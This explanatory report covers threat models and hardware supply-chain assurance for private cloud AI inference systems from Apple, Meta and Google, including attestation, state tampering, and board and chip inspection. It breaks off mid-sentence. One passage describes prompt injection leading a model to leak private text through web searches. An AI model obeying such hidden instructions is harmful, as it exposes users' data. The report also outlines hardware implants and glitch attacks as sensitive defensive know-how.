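# Threat Models and Hardware Supply-Chain Assurance for Cloud AI Inference

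## Why cloud AI servers read prompts, and what protects them

In cloud AI inference, a provider runs a trained AI model on its servers to answer requests that users send over the internet. A request, or prompt, may contain a private message, a medical question or a draft contract. The server has to decrypt the prompt to answer it, and the user cannot physically inspect the server. A threat model is a statement of what such a system protects, which attackers it protects against, what those attackers can do, and what is out of scope. Hardware supply-chain assurance is the work of establishing that the server is the machine its designers intended, with nothing added or swapped between chip design and the day it starts handling prompts.

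Threat models and hardware supply-chain assurance became pressing for AI when phone makers and messaging companies began sending personal data to models too large to run on a phone. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for heavier Apple Intelligence requests. Meta described Private Processing, which summarizes WhatsApp messages and suggests wording, in June 2025, and Google followed with Private AI Compute that November. In June 2026 Apple extended its system to servers in Google's data centers, according to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Apple's 2024 design post, *Private Cloud Compute*, accounts for an attacker with physical access to a server and the skill to defeat some of its hardware protections. A state-level attacker fits that description. This is a government, or a group with similar resources, that can intercept shipments, recruit insiders, alter hardware or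 compel companies.

### The path of one prompt

For *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices. They found that macOS 15.4 sent requests for summaries of long emails and suggested replies to the cloud, but handled proofreading and image generation on the device. The device made this choice without telling the user and offered no setting to keep everything local.

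Before the email leaves the phone, a load balancer, which distributes work among servers, sends the phone a short list of nodes, the servers that process users' requests. The phone checks the nodes' credentials and encrypts the prompt to the keys of those that pass. It attaches an anonymous token, which shows that the request comes from a legitimate device without revealing whose it is.

The encrypted package goes to a relay run by an outside company, which can see the phone's network address but has no key to the contents. The relay forwards the package to Apple's gateway and load balancer, which can read the token and a little routing information, such as the model the request needs, but not the user's address or the prompt. Only the node holds the key. It decrypts the email, runs the model on it, sends the summary back encrypted and deletes its copy.

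| Point on the path | User's network address | Email and summary |
|---|---|---|
| Phone | known | readable |
| Relay | visible | encrypted |
| Gateway and load balancer | hidden | encrypted |
| Node, while the model runs | hidden | readable |
| Return trip to the phone | visible only to the relay | encrypted |

The separation in the middle column holds only if Apple and the relay's operator do not pool their records. Even then, the node can still learn who is writing, since an email usually has names in it. Cryptography alone cannot force a node to delete what it has read, as Dittmar and colleagues also point out, so deletion depends on the node's software.

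The other two companies' systems follow the same outline but have more machines at the end. In Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a server called the orchestrator receives the request and passes it to other servers that hold the models. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) has a frontend server, then an inference pipeline, then machines with Google's own AI chips, called TPUs. Traffic between these machines is encrypted, but more than one machine decrypts the user's data. In Google's design, the phone checks only the frontend and each server checks the next, so the phone relies on the servers in between to check the model server.

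In a normal cloud service, by contrast, web encryption often ends when a request reaches the provider, and the prompt then moves through the provider's systems in readable form. Apple gives the example of a load balancer that ends up logging thousands of requests wholesale while engineers troubleshoot it. Administrators usually have emergency access that nobody can effectively limit while they are using it, which is why criminals try to steal their credentials. A provider may state that it keeps no logs, but outsiders have no general way to check. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, describes a choice between a promise about how a service handles data and technical limits on what the service can do with it.

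### Why end-to-end encryption does not fit

WhatsApp and iMessage protect messages from the companies that carry them. The sender's phone encrypts each message, the recipient's phone decrypts it, and the servers in between handle only ciphertext. This works because those servers can deliver a message without reading it. A language model needs readable text because it computes its response by turning the words of the prompt into numbers and multiplying them by billions of learned weights. Good ciphertext is indistinguishable from random data, so a model that received it would produce meaningless output.

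Fully homomorphic encryption would solve this in principle, because it lets a server compute on ciphertext without decrypting it, but it is slow. In *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), processing a 128-token prompt (about a hundred words) with the small model Llama-3-8B took 94.5 seconds on one Nvidia H100, a data-center AI chip, and 25.3 seconds on eight. Generating the answer is even slower. In *ROSETTA* (Yu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), each output token took 5.2 to 6.8 minutes on one A100, an older chip.

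Practical systems let the server read the prompt and try to constrain the server. Apple and Meta both describe the link from phone to node as end-to-end encrypted. That is accurate for the link, but one of the two ends is now a computer in a company's data center. Meta acknowledges the difference, writing that its system aims for the same level of privacy as end-to-end encryption but uses different technology with different guarantees.

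### Protected hardware and measured software

The central part of that technology is the trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area meant to keep the machine's operator from reading or changing what runs inside. Whoever runs a computer normally controls everything on it, but under the definition Meta takes from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, unauthorized parties cannot view or alter data in use, and they cannot alter the code. Those parties can include the system's administrators and the hardware's owner.

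The common form of this protection in data centers is the confidential VM. A virtual machine (VM) is a software-defined computer that shares a physical server with others. The program that supervises them, the hypervisor, can ordinarily read all of their memory. In a confidential VM, the processor encrypts that memory with a key the hypervisor never receives. Meta uses AMD's version, SEV-SNP, with Nvidia H100 chips in a matching confidential mode. However, Meta notes that the memory on those Nvidia chips is not encrypted, and that AMD does not claim to protect against certain side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as a program's use of the processor's cache.

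Each of Apple's original nodes is a whole server built on Apple's own chips, and Apple left out the remote shells and debugging tools that administrators normally use. Google runs its frontends in AMD confidential VMs, but for its TPU machines it claims only properties "comparable to a typical TEE".

These choices change the size of the trusted computing base, meaning all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold. Confidential VMs are attractive because they take the hypervisor out of this set, but that helps only if the hardware boundary holds. For its servers at Google, Apple instead includes every component, from firmware (the low-level code that starts and controls hardware) through the host's operating system to the application, so that all of it falls under the same inspection rules. Apple says it does not want to depend on confidential computing alone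 to stop side-channel attacks.

How can anyone outside know which software a server is running? The starting point is a measurement, which in this field means a cryptographic hash: a short fingerprint of a piece of firmware or software that comes out different if anyone changes the original. In measured boot, as Bartock, Souppaya and colleagues (2022), in *Hardware-Enabled Security*, describe it, each piece of software measures the next one before handing over control. A protected chip stores the results in a register that software can add to but cannot overwrite. Formally, the register's new value is

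r_new = H(r_old ∥ m),

where m is the latest measurement, ∥ means joining two values end to end, and H is the hash function.

In a toy example, H multiplies the register's old value by 7, adds the new measurement, and keeps the last three digits. The register starts at 0, and the measurements are 412 for the firmware, 87 for the operating system and 530 for the application.

- After the firmware, the register holds 412.
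- After the operating system, 7 × 412 + 87 = 2971, so it holds 971.
- After the application, 7 × 971 + 530 = 7327, so it holds 327.

If someone alters the firmware so that it measures 413, the register goes to 413, then 978, then 376. The final value is no longer 327, which reveals the change even though the operating system and the application are untouched. The altered firmware cannot prevent this, because the chip recorded its measurement before it ran. Under the toy rule, an attacker could still bring the final value back to 327 by supplying an application that measures 481. Nobody knows a feasible way to do this with a real hash function such as SHA-256.

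The root of trust is the chip or fixed code that takes the first measurement. Nothing earlier can check it, so later checks rest on the assumption that it is trustworthy. A compromised root of trust could record the expected value for any firmware. Designers therefore keep it small and often burn it into read-only memory so that attackers can't change it. Bartock and colleagues point out that this also prevents the maker from repairing it.

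Attestation lets someone check the stored value remotely. The hardware signs its identity and measurements with a key tied to the chip. The phone verifies the signature and compares the measurements with ones it accepts. Apple's devices encrypt prompts only to nodes whose measurements match a release in a public log, where researchers can find and examine the software.

A correct measurement shows that a server loaded the expected software, but that software may still have vulnerabilities. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited Meta's system for WhatsApp, it found 28 issues, including eight severe enough that attackers could have bypassed the privacy guarantees (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). Measurements also cover code and configuration but not wiring, so they would not detect a listening device clipped onto a circuit board.

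### Where someone could alter a server

Because of that gap, the history of the physical machine matters. Many companies handle a server and its parts before it processes its first prompt, and people still handle it afterwards. Each stage of the server's life gives an attacker a different opportunity.

| Stage | One way to tamper |
|---|---|
| Chip design | An insider adds hidden logic to the design files |
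| Fabrication | A chip plant alters the patterns it prints, changing some circuits |
| Board assembly | A worker solders on an extra component or substitutes a doctored one |
| Shipping | An agency intercepts the crate and installs its own firmware |
| Installation | A technician racks a substitute machine in place of the genuine one |
| Operation | An insider attaches a probe to the memory of a running server |
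| Repair | A supplier sends a spare part with a malicious chip inside |
| Disposal | A recycler extracts keys or data from discarded parts |

Some of these would be very hard to notice from software. Bartock and colleagues cite LoJax, malware discovered in 2018 that infected a computer's firmware, survived reinstallation of the operating system and escaped standard virus scans run inside it. Because LoJax was code, a measurement could in principle detect it, but an extra component on the board may leave every measurement unchanged.

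Attacks at different stages also differ in their reach and in how easy they are to detect. A change to a chip's design could affect every server that uses the chip, but the attacker cannot easily choose whose prompts those servers will handle, and investigators could find the flaw by examining any one of thousands of machines. A probe in one data center is easier to hide, but it captures only what passes through one machine.

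Providers protect prompts in three ways. First, they make tampering difficult and detectable. Apple, for example, takes high-resolution images of a server's components at the factory, seals the server, activates a switch that detects opening, and checks the server again on arrival. Second, they require each server to prove that it has valid credentials and approved software before a phone will send it a prompt. Third, they limit what an attacker can get from one compromised server by deleting data after each request and routing requests so that nobody can direct a chosen person's prompts to a chosen server.

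Inspection, attestation and routing would not be enough individually. Inspectors will miss things, and attestation can pass a server with altered wiring, so the routing has to be designed as if some server is already compromised. But routing helps only while compromised servers are rare. If an attacker had altered a tenth of the servers and requests were spread evenly, about a tenth of all prompts would reach those servers without the attacker having to target any.

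## Deciding which attackers to defend against

How many servers an attacker can alter depends on who the attacker is. A burglar with a stolen badge might alter the servers in one rack, while a government with influence over a circuit-board factory might alter those in a whole delivery. Until the designers of a private inference system say which attackers it has to withstand, they can't tell how much inspection is enough, and outsiders can't tell whether the system has failed.

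### The parts of a threat model

A threat model needs an asset, an attacker, the attacker's access and abilities, and a list of exclusions. One entry for the email summary in the previous section might look like this.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Asset | The email and its summary while the node holds them in readable form |
| Attacker | A data-center technician working for a foreign intelligence service |
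| Access | One hour alone with one running server |
| Abilities | Can fit an interposer, a device placed between two components to read or change the signals passing between them; cannot choose whose requests reach the server |
| Exclusions | Shutting the server down; forcing the chipmaker to sign false credentials |

A small change to one entry in a threat model can change the whole defense. If the technician could choose whose requests reach the server, one interposer would be enough to read a particular person's email, and the designers would have to protect every machine perfectly. Almost all threat models exclude shutdowns, because whoever controls a machine's power can always turn it off.

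AMD had to add new protections to its confidential VMs when it assumed a stronger attacker. The first two versions assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that might have bugs but was not trying to harm the VMs it supervised (AMD, 2020). For the third version, SEV-SNP, AMD assumed that the hypervisor, the host's firmware and the attached devices might all be malicious and working together. A malicious hypervisor cannot read encrypted memory, but it could save an encrypted page and put the old copy back later. If the VM had revoked an administrator's key in the meantime, restoring the old page would make it accept the key again. To prevent this kind of replay attack, SEV-SNP keeps a table of which VM owns each page and lets only the owner write to that page. When the VM reads the page, it gets either what it last wrote or an error.

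A threat model also needs to state where protection of the asset ends. Meta names users' messages as the primary asset of its WhatsApp system, and the protected software, the host hardware and the cryptographic keys as secondary ones. However, some features let the model search the web by writing up to five queries of up to 100 characters each. These queries leave the protected environment in readable form and go first to Meta's ordinary servers, then to a search company. Users can see the queries and can switch web search off.

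Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in text the model will read. If a hidden instruction got the model to copy private text into its web searches, it could release up to 500 characters per prompt. Meta gives prompt injection as one reason for limiting searches to five, but in the part of its threat model that covers prompt injection, it dismisses the risk of a leak because, it says, these features share no data with anyone else.

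### Prompts and weights

Besides users' prompts, an inference server holds the model's weights, which are also worth stealing and may have cost a great deal to train. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer Anthropic, treats prompts and weights as distinct assets that need separate designs. It also assumes that the user, the model's owner and the company whose machines run the model are separate parties that do not trust one another.

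Prompts and model weights need different defenses because a node can delete a prompt seconds after answering it, but has to keep the weights for as long as it runs the model. Spreading requests over many nodes limits how much of one user's data a compromised node can see, but it doesn't protect the weights, since every node running the same model needs the same weights.

Their size, however, makes weights easier to protect than prompts. The largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters, which at one byte each take up hundreds of gigabytes to a few terabytes. A cap on outgoing traffic could therefore slow the theft of weights considerably, but a prompt is usually only a few kilobytes and would fit under almost any cap.

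Key storage also differs. A phone can encrypt each prompt with a fresh key, whereas a model's owner typically encrypts the weights once and releases the key only to a TEE that passes attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the cloud company also runs the service that stores this key, it can decrypt the weights itself, which defeats the protection promised to the owner.

RAND, a research organization, recommends that models whose theft would be dangerous have security levels that can withstand attackers ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable governments. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list RAND's conditions for using a TEE at these levels, the first of which is protection against physical attacks. Current hardware does not fully meet this condition.

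### What governments have done to hardware

Designers can check their picture of a state-level attacker against the public record, which is thin and of very uneven quality.

The strongest evidence is an internal US National Security Agency (NSA) report from 2010, which the former contractor Edward Snowden copied and the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in his book *No Place to Hide* in May 2014. According to the report, the agency diverted servers and routers on their way to foreign targets to a secret location, where staff installed implants that would later contact the agency, then repackaged the equipment and sent it on. A photograph shows people opening a Cisco carton, and the report mentions one implant that called back after several months. An agency manager was describing routine work to colleagues, so there is little reason to doubt that the interceptions happened, but the report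 does not establish how common they were.

An NSA catalog that *Der Spiegel* published in December 2013 describes a hardware implant for Dell servers that used the processor's debugging port to keep the agency's software in place. The entry is good evidence that the agency had the implant, but weaker evidence that it used the implant on any particular machine.

Cisco said it did not help governments weaken its products. In 2015 its security chief, John Stewart, said the company had begun shipping equipment for some worried customers to addresses with no connection to them. An agency that wanted one customer's router could no longer identify it by the shipping label. Private inference systems apply the same idea to prompts by making it hard for an attacker to tell which ones belong to a particular user.

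The best-known allegation is much harder to believe. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese military operatives had planted tiny chips on server boards made for the US company Supermicro, and that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon. The magazine cited 17 unnamed people. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued detailed denials, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Supermicro then hired outside investigators, who found no malicious hardware on the boards they tested. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a follow-up article in 2021.

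Nobody has publicly produced one of the altered boards. If thousands of them had shipped, one should probably have surfaced by now, so the evidence that this attack took place is weak. But the method is feasible. In December 2018 the researcher Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small implant of this kind on a Supermicro board. Apple denied the story but still designed Private Cloud Compute to defend against attackers who tamper with servers in the supply chain.

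The third case has the least evidence. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for location tracking in exported chips, and claims by American experts that tracking and remote shutdown were technically mature. It published no technical finding about the H20. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied that the company's chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. There is reason to suspect both governments' motives, since Washington had just reversed a ban on selling the chip and Beijing was encouraging companies to buy Chinese ones. The dispute provides almost no evidence of an actual backdoor, but it does show why the chipmaker belongs on the list of possible attackers, since Nvidia's customers had no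 practical way to check its denial.

Two weeks later Reuters reported, citing two unnamed people, that US authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, and in a few cases inside the servers, to catch smuggling to China. The report relies on one news agency's sources, but it fits the NSA's older practice of opening equipment in transit. The record is enough to include tampering during shipping in the threat model. Whether to include tampering at the board factory or in the chip's design is a matter of judgment, because the public evidence neither establishes it nor rules it out.

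### Who covers what

The table compares six published threat models. "In" means the company aims to defend against the attack, whether or not the defense works. The companies' documents don't use these five headings, so some entries are inferences from what each company trusts.

| System | Physical access | Supply-chain tampering | Malicious staff | Side channels | Legal compulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
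| Apple Private Cloud Compute | In | In | In | In for servers at Google | Not named |
| Google Private AI Compute | Partly: memory encryption | Out for Google's own chips | In | Partly | Out if it binds all of Google |
| Meta Private Processing | In, with stated doubts | In, except collusion with chipmakers | In | Partly: extra controls | Not named |
| Intel TDX | Partly: some attacks on memory | Out: Intel trusted | In, if they use software | Partly | Out if it binds Intel |
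| AMD SEV-SNP | Only attacks on memory taken offline | Out: AMD trusted | In, if they use software | Mostly out | Out if it binds AMD |
| Nvidia confidential mode | Partly: link to the processor | Out: Nvidia trusted | In, if they use software | Partly: locks performance counters | Out if it binds Nvidia |

The bottom three rows also apply to the top three, because Meta builds on AMD and Nvidia, Google builds on AMD, and Apple's servers at Google use Intel and Nvidia chips. When a chipmaker excludes an attack, service providers that use its chips have to defend against it some other way.

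Physical access is the largest gap. AMD covers cold-boot attacks, in which someone removes or restarts memory chips and analyzes what remains on them. It excludes attacks on the memory connection of a running machine, reasoning that they are complex and require considerable local access and resources. Those requirements are a fair reason to ignore a burglar, but a state-level attacker could meet them. After researchers carried out such an attack in 2025, AMD stated in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no fix because physical attacks were out of scope.

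Intel's position is less clear. Its white paper on TDX, Intel's version of confidential VMs, lists capturing and modifying memory contents among the physical attacks that TDX helps defend against, but excludes physical replay. After the 2025 attack, Intel stated in *TEE.fail* (2025) that such attacks were out of scope and that this had already been its position. A customer who had read only the white paper could reasonably have expected more protection.

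Nvidia encrypts traffic between its GPU and the CPU but leaves the GPU's own memory unencrypted. In the H100 generation, the links between GPUs are also unencrypted. Meta considers the risk limited because the memory sits inside the GPU's package, the links are very fast, and nobody sells equipment to tap them. The lack of commercial equipment would not stop an agency that builds its own.

Customers often don't know about these exclusions. *Ars Technica*'s *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses from Nvidia* (2025) found that none of the three chipmakers displayed them prominently, and that more than a dozen organizations gave confusing or false assurances about TEEs. Even RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, a guide for people securing AI systems, repeats a company's claim that such hardware is "tamper-proof against physical access".

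The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2025) thinks the chipmakers are wrong to draw the line there, arguing in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an attacker with physical access is exactly what these products exist to resist. The industry's own aim is more modest. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote it, the Confidential Computing Consortium wants to ensure that spying by a machine's operator is "not an economically or logically viable attack". By that standard, a product can succeed if it stops a dishonest technician but fail against an intelligence agency, which may find a more expensive attack worthwhile.

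*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) describes two ways to close the gap. One is for an outside party to certify the building and the hardware in it, with sensors to detect intrusion. The other is to extend the TEE's own threat model to cover physical attacks and tampering at the chip factory, but this is less likely because it would require new chip designs.

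Certifying a data center's physical security helps less when the attacker is the company that owns it. Meta lists physical attacks and compromised hardware as threats and answers them with memory encryption, data-center security and anonymous routing, while conceding that defending against physical access adds a lot of complexity. The ACLU, an American civil-liberties group, argues that the biggest concern for WhatsApp users would be an insider at Meta. The guards who keep strangers away from the servers also work for Meta. Meta treats its own insiders and its suppliers as separate attackers, and explicitly puts collusion with its hardware vendors out of scope.

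NCC Group, an outside firm, spent 100 person-days assessing Google's system for the company in 2025. It concluded that the system protects users well against a rogue administrator, even one with hypervisor-level access to many servers, but not against Google acting as a whole. Google designs the AI chips and runs the central service that decides which servers are genuine, so it could approve an altered server that copies out users' data. NCC Group considered this unavoidable and knew of no commercially reasonable safeguard that Google had left out. Its assessment did not cover the AMD-based platform underneath the frontend servers.

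Vendors also defend only partially against side channels. AMD leaves protection against cache attacks to programmers, advising them to write sensitive code that resists such attacks. NCC Group found a timing leak in Google's relay that might, under particular conditions, reveal who had sent a request. Google acknowledged the leak as a theoretical risk but replied that traffic from many users adds enough noise to make it difficult to match requests to senders.

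Most of the column on legal compulsion is inferred. A government that compels an administrator to cooperate gets no further than it would by bribing that person. But an order to the company that signs the software or makes the chips bypasses the defenses, and none of the six companies claims to withstand one.

### Why Apple plans for broken nodes

Apple's threat model is the most demanding in the table, and it starts from five requirements that Apple set for Private Cloud Compute in 2024:

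1. Stateless computation: a node uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards, including in logs.
2. Enforceable guarantees: technical limits have to uphold the promises, so Apple must be able to analyze every component on which a promise depends.
3. No privileged runtime access: staff have no way around the protections, even during an outage, and cannot load extra software to create one.
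4. Non-targetability: an attacker cannot go after chosen users without attempting a broad compromise of the whole system.
5. Verifiable transparency: outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the servers handling real requests run the same software.

The first three rely on the node's hardware working correctly. An attacker who has compromised that hardware could make the node copy prompts while appearing to follow the rules. The fifth might not reveal this, because researchers inspect software. Non-targetability is the remaining protection when the others fail on a particular machine, and Apple says it must hold even against attackers who tamper with nodes in the supply chain or get into its data centers.

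Apple therefore assumes that a sufficiently skilled attacker will sometimes be able to extract data from a node while it is processing a request. It aims to make hardware attacks on many nodes too expensive and too likely to be discovered, and to make attacks on a few nodes useless for spying on a particular person. Many traditional services fall far short of the second goal. In Apple's example, every application server holds the password to the whole user database, so breaking into any one server exposes every user's data.

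Some invented numbers show why this changes the attacker's problem. Suppose that altering a server costs $1 million and that each alteration has a one-in-a-thousand chance of discovery. In the traditional service, $1 million buys access to any user, with a 99.9% chance of going unnoticed. Now take a fleet of 10,000 nodes, with requests spread evenly and each request readable by one node. For an even chance of catching one particular request, the attacker has to alter 5,000 servers at a cost of $5 billion. If the chances of discovery are independent, the probability that all 5,000 alterations stay hidden is

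0.999^5000 ≈ 0.007,

or less than 1%.

The real odds are worse, because someone who sends many requests gives the attacker many chances, and an attacker who compromises the factory may be able to alter thousands of servers for little more than the cost of altering one. The approach therefore still depends on the supply-chain checks.

### A ranking from Apple and a warning from ANSSI

In June 2026 Ivan Krstić, Apple's head of security engineering, proposed a general scale for cloud AI at the Confidential Computing Summit in San Francisco. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) describes the scale's four levels. At Level 0, users rely on little more than the provider's policies. Level 1 adds measured boot, tamper-resistant logs and a sealed environment for running the model. Level 2 adds anonymous access, non-targetability and software that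 outsiders can verify. Level 3, which Apple calls "Frontier Security and Privacy", adds defenses against sophisticated side-channel attacks and hardware supply-chain compromise, and reduces how much users must trust the cloud company.

According to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *Confidential Computing Summit 2026* (2026), Krstić argued that most systems now in use reach the first level at best. Apple has its own product to rate on this scale, and the top level closely matches what it had announced earlier that month. Apple said that, besides taking precautions against side channels, it would record all the Google hardware in the system in an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger, so that nobody should be able to remove or change an entry unnoticed. It would also base attestation for the most sensitive components on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors.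 Apple said in the same announcement that these servers would reach the full set of protections only gradually, over the summer.

A single ranking also fits other systems imperfectly. Meta's system looks like Level 2, with its relay, anonymous credentials and public log, and Meta considers supply-chain threats as well. Google's is harder to place. The Hacker News' *Google Launches Private AI Compute* (2025) lists outside relays and anonymous tokens, both Level 2 protections, but in November 2025 Google still described outside inspection of its attestation evidence as a plan for future releases. Krstić's levels are a useful checklist of questions to ask a provider, but their ranking is Apple's opinion.

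The French cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, does not sell inference services and is far more cautious. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) considers four attackers: another customer on the same machine, a malicious administrator, someone with physical access, and the manufacturer or its supply chain. The last group includes anyone powerful enough to coerce suppliers.

ANSSI expects ordinary virtual machines to be adequate against other customers and recommends confidential VMs as an extra layer. It calls confidential computing the only hardware-based protection on the market against an administrator, but not secure enough to stop one who mounts targeted, active attacks. Hardware vendors don't promise protection against physical or supply-chain attackers, including state-level ones. ANSSI also notes that researchers have regularly broken confidential computing protections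 over the past ten years, and that none of the main platforms has been evaluated under Common Criteria, the international scheme for assessing security products.

It therefore advises anyone who regards a cloud provider as potentially hostile not to rely on confidential computing, and to move to a trusted provider or to dedicated hardware in a physically controlled place. For a phone user, the nearest equivalent is to run the model on the phone. Dittmar and colleagues found that Apple offered no setting in macOS 15.4 to guarantee that a model runs on the user's device.

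ANSSI is especially skeptical of ready-made "confidential services", in which the provider runs both the protected environment and the software inside it. It says users can never meaningfully attest such a service and should treat it with the same caution as an ordinary one. Private Cloud Compute and Private Processing are services of this general type that use public logs to address the objection. This partly works, since a phone can refuse a server whose software is not in the log. However, the phone's checking code comes from the same company that runs the service, and a software log does not protect against a tampered circuit board.

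Apple and ANSSI both hold that confidential computing alone is insufficient against a hostile party who controls the machine. ANSSI concludes that users need a provider they can trust, while Apple adds further protections so that users need to trust the provider less. Whether Apple's approach works against a state depends first on how reliably inspectors can detect an altered server.

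## Inspecting boards and chips for tampering

Inspectors are much more likely to find a change on a circuit board than one inside a chip. A board has tens to thousands of components, while a chip can have more than a billion transistors. Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor estimate in *SoK*, a review of attacks on circuit boards, that the features an attacker must alter on a board are a hundred to a million times the size of those on a chip. These differences also make board attacks cheaper to carry out.

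The table compares the main inspection methods. The times and prices for boards are rough figures from *The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta et al., 2020).

| Method | Time and cost | An implant it catches | An implant it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Seconds per image; cameras cost $100 to $5,000 | An extra chip soldered onto the surface | A device made to look like the part it replaced |
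| X-ray | Hours for a 3D image | A component buried between the board's layers | A genuine memory chip loaded with altered firmware |
| Electrical tests | Roughly $20,000 to $50,000 and up | A device that changes the resistance at a tested point | A device on a connection nobody tests |
| Stripping a chip under an electron microscope | Many hours of skilled work; destroys the chip | A logic cell swapped for one that looks different | A swap between two cells that look the same |

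### Photographs and X-rays

Software can compare a photograph of each board with one of a board known to be good. It can also identify the components, read their part numbers and check them against the bill of materials, which lists every part that should be there. This works well for finding added, missing or mislabeled parts.

The Supermicro implant that Trammell Hudson demonstrated in 2018 shows how an attacker could evade inspection by camera. Hudson proposed replacing a resistor on the line through which a server's management controller, a small computer for remote administration, reads its firmware. The replacement would contain a tiny circuit that could change 1s to 0s as the controller read the firmware. Because unused flash memory reads as a long run of 1s, the circuit could insert its own program there. Hudson's prototype showed that firmware can be altered in transit. The replacement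 would look like a resistor in a photograph, but an X-ray should reveal the circuit inside.

After Bloomberg's story about Supermicro, the University of Florida (2018) quoted Mark Tehranipoor, the head of its hardware security institute, who said the institute's scanning system could have found the reported rogue part "in a matter of seconds to minutes". Nobody could check this claim without an altered board. Two years later, Mehta and colleagues wrote that automated component recognition was promising under controlled conditions but significantly worse in real inspections, where lighting, board color and crowded components caused errors.

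Even a small error rate matters when there are many components. If a board has 2,000 components and the software wrongly flags one in 10,000 components, about 18% of clean boards will have at least one false alarm, or roughly 180 in a delivery of 1,000. Someone has to examine each of these boards, and inspectors who get used to false alarms may dismiss a real implant as another false alarm.

### Electrical measurement

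An in-circuit test uses probes to measure quantities such as resistance and capacitance at points on the board. A functional test feeds the board realistic inputs and checks its outputs. Manufacturers developed both to find defects, so a board can pass with an implant that either doesn't affect the tested points or stays inactive until it receives a signal.

Newer methods measure side effects of tampering that are harder to avoid, such as changes in the impedance of a board's power supply network. Impedance is the network's resistance to alternating current at a given frequency. Every component and track affects it, so adding a component shifts it, and altering the circuits inside a chip can too. *ChipletQuake* (2025) uses sensors on the chip itself to measure impedance and check packages that combine several pieces of silicon. The shift depends on the size and location of the change, so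 a small, well-placed implant may be hard to detect.

Most inspections happen at a single point in time, but some electrical methods can monitor a server after it enters service. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) builds on earlier research into detecting tampering by measuring radio waves inside an enclosure, since inserting a probe disturbs them. Earlier experiments showed that this could work in a running 19-inch server.

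Harrison, Tehranipoor and colleagues found that researchers mostly report which test implants they detected, and that each team chooses its own test implants. They knew of no comprehensive study of how much readings vary with temperature or normal manufacturing differences. Without such a study, a company can't reliably estimate how often any of these methods would catch a realistic implant.

### The reference has to be trustworthy

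Inspectors need a trusted sample or model, called a golden reference, to compare a board with. If an insider adds a malicious component to the original design, the reference contains it too, and every board matches. The same happens if the sample board came from a batch that someone had already altered.

An operator can also do without a golden reference by measuring each server when it arrives and comparing later measurements with the first. This can reveal a probe fitted afterwards, but not an implant added at the factory, because the implant is already part of the baseline.

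Access to a reference depends on who is inspecting. A company that designs its own boards has the layouts and parts lists, but a customer often has only the finished product. Data sheets rarely describe a chip's texture and markings in enough detail to replace a sample. Apple images the components of each of its nodes and, as their designer, knows what should be there. A cloud company that wanted to check an Nvidia GPU down to the transistors would need Nvidia's confidential layout, and would still have to trust that layout.

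### Making board implants useless

Harrison and colleagues think designers should rely first on cryptography and then on inspection. If two chips encrypt and authenticate the data they exchange, an implant on the wire between them cannot read the data or change it unnoticed, however well hidden it is. A controller that checked a signature on its firmware would reject the code added by Hudson's false resistor. An attacker would then have to tamper with a chip, which is much harder.

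Game consoles have been a test of this approach because their owners have every opportunity to alter them. Microsoft's original Xbox sent a secret key unencrypted between two chips because Microsoft assumed amateurs could not tap such a fast connection. Hackers tapped it and published the key. Meta accepts unencrypted links between Nvidia GPUs for uncomfortably similar reasons.

The next console, the Xbox 360, had much better cryptography, but attackers bypassed it using the processor's reset line, which carried no secret data. They sent a very short pulse down the line just as the processor was comparing the software's hash with the expected one. The comparison then succeeded, and the console ran the attackers' code. Microsoft eventually stopped this with random delays, repeated checks and better filtering of the reset signal. Reset and power lines cannot be encrypted, so even a board with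 good cryptography needs either an inspection of those lines or a chip that tolerates interference.

A private inference system should use both cryptography and physical inspection. Cryptography reduces the number of places where an implant would be useful, so inspectors have fewer places to search. But it assumes that the chips themselves have not been tampered with, and Harrison and colleagues do not think designers can take this for granted against a state-level attacker.

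### Malicious changes inside chips

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Most chip designers send their layouts to an outside factory, and researchers have spent years studying what a dishonest factory could do. Their examples come from laboratories. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni et al., 2013) presented one of the best-known examples and noted that nobody had yet found a hardware Trojan in use.

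Their Trojan changes only the dopants, impurities that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. It adds no wires or transistors. Changing the dopants in a few transistors can fix a circuit's output permanently at 1 without altering the metal wiring or the other layers that inspectors usually photograph.

Becker and colleagues applied this to the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator encrypts a random 128-bit value with a random 128-bit key. The Trojan fixed the whole key and all but 32 bits of the other value. The output still passed a standard suite of statistical tests from NIST, the US standards agency, because encrypted numbers look random even when they come from a small set. The processor's self-test compares a checksum with the expected one, and an attacker can choose the fixed bits so that the checksum still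 matches.

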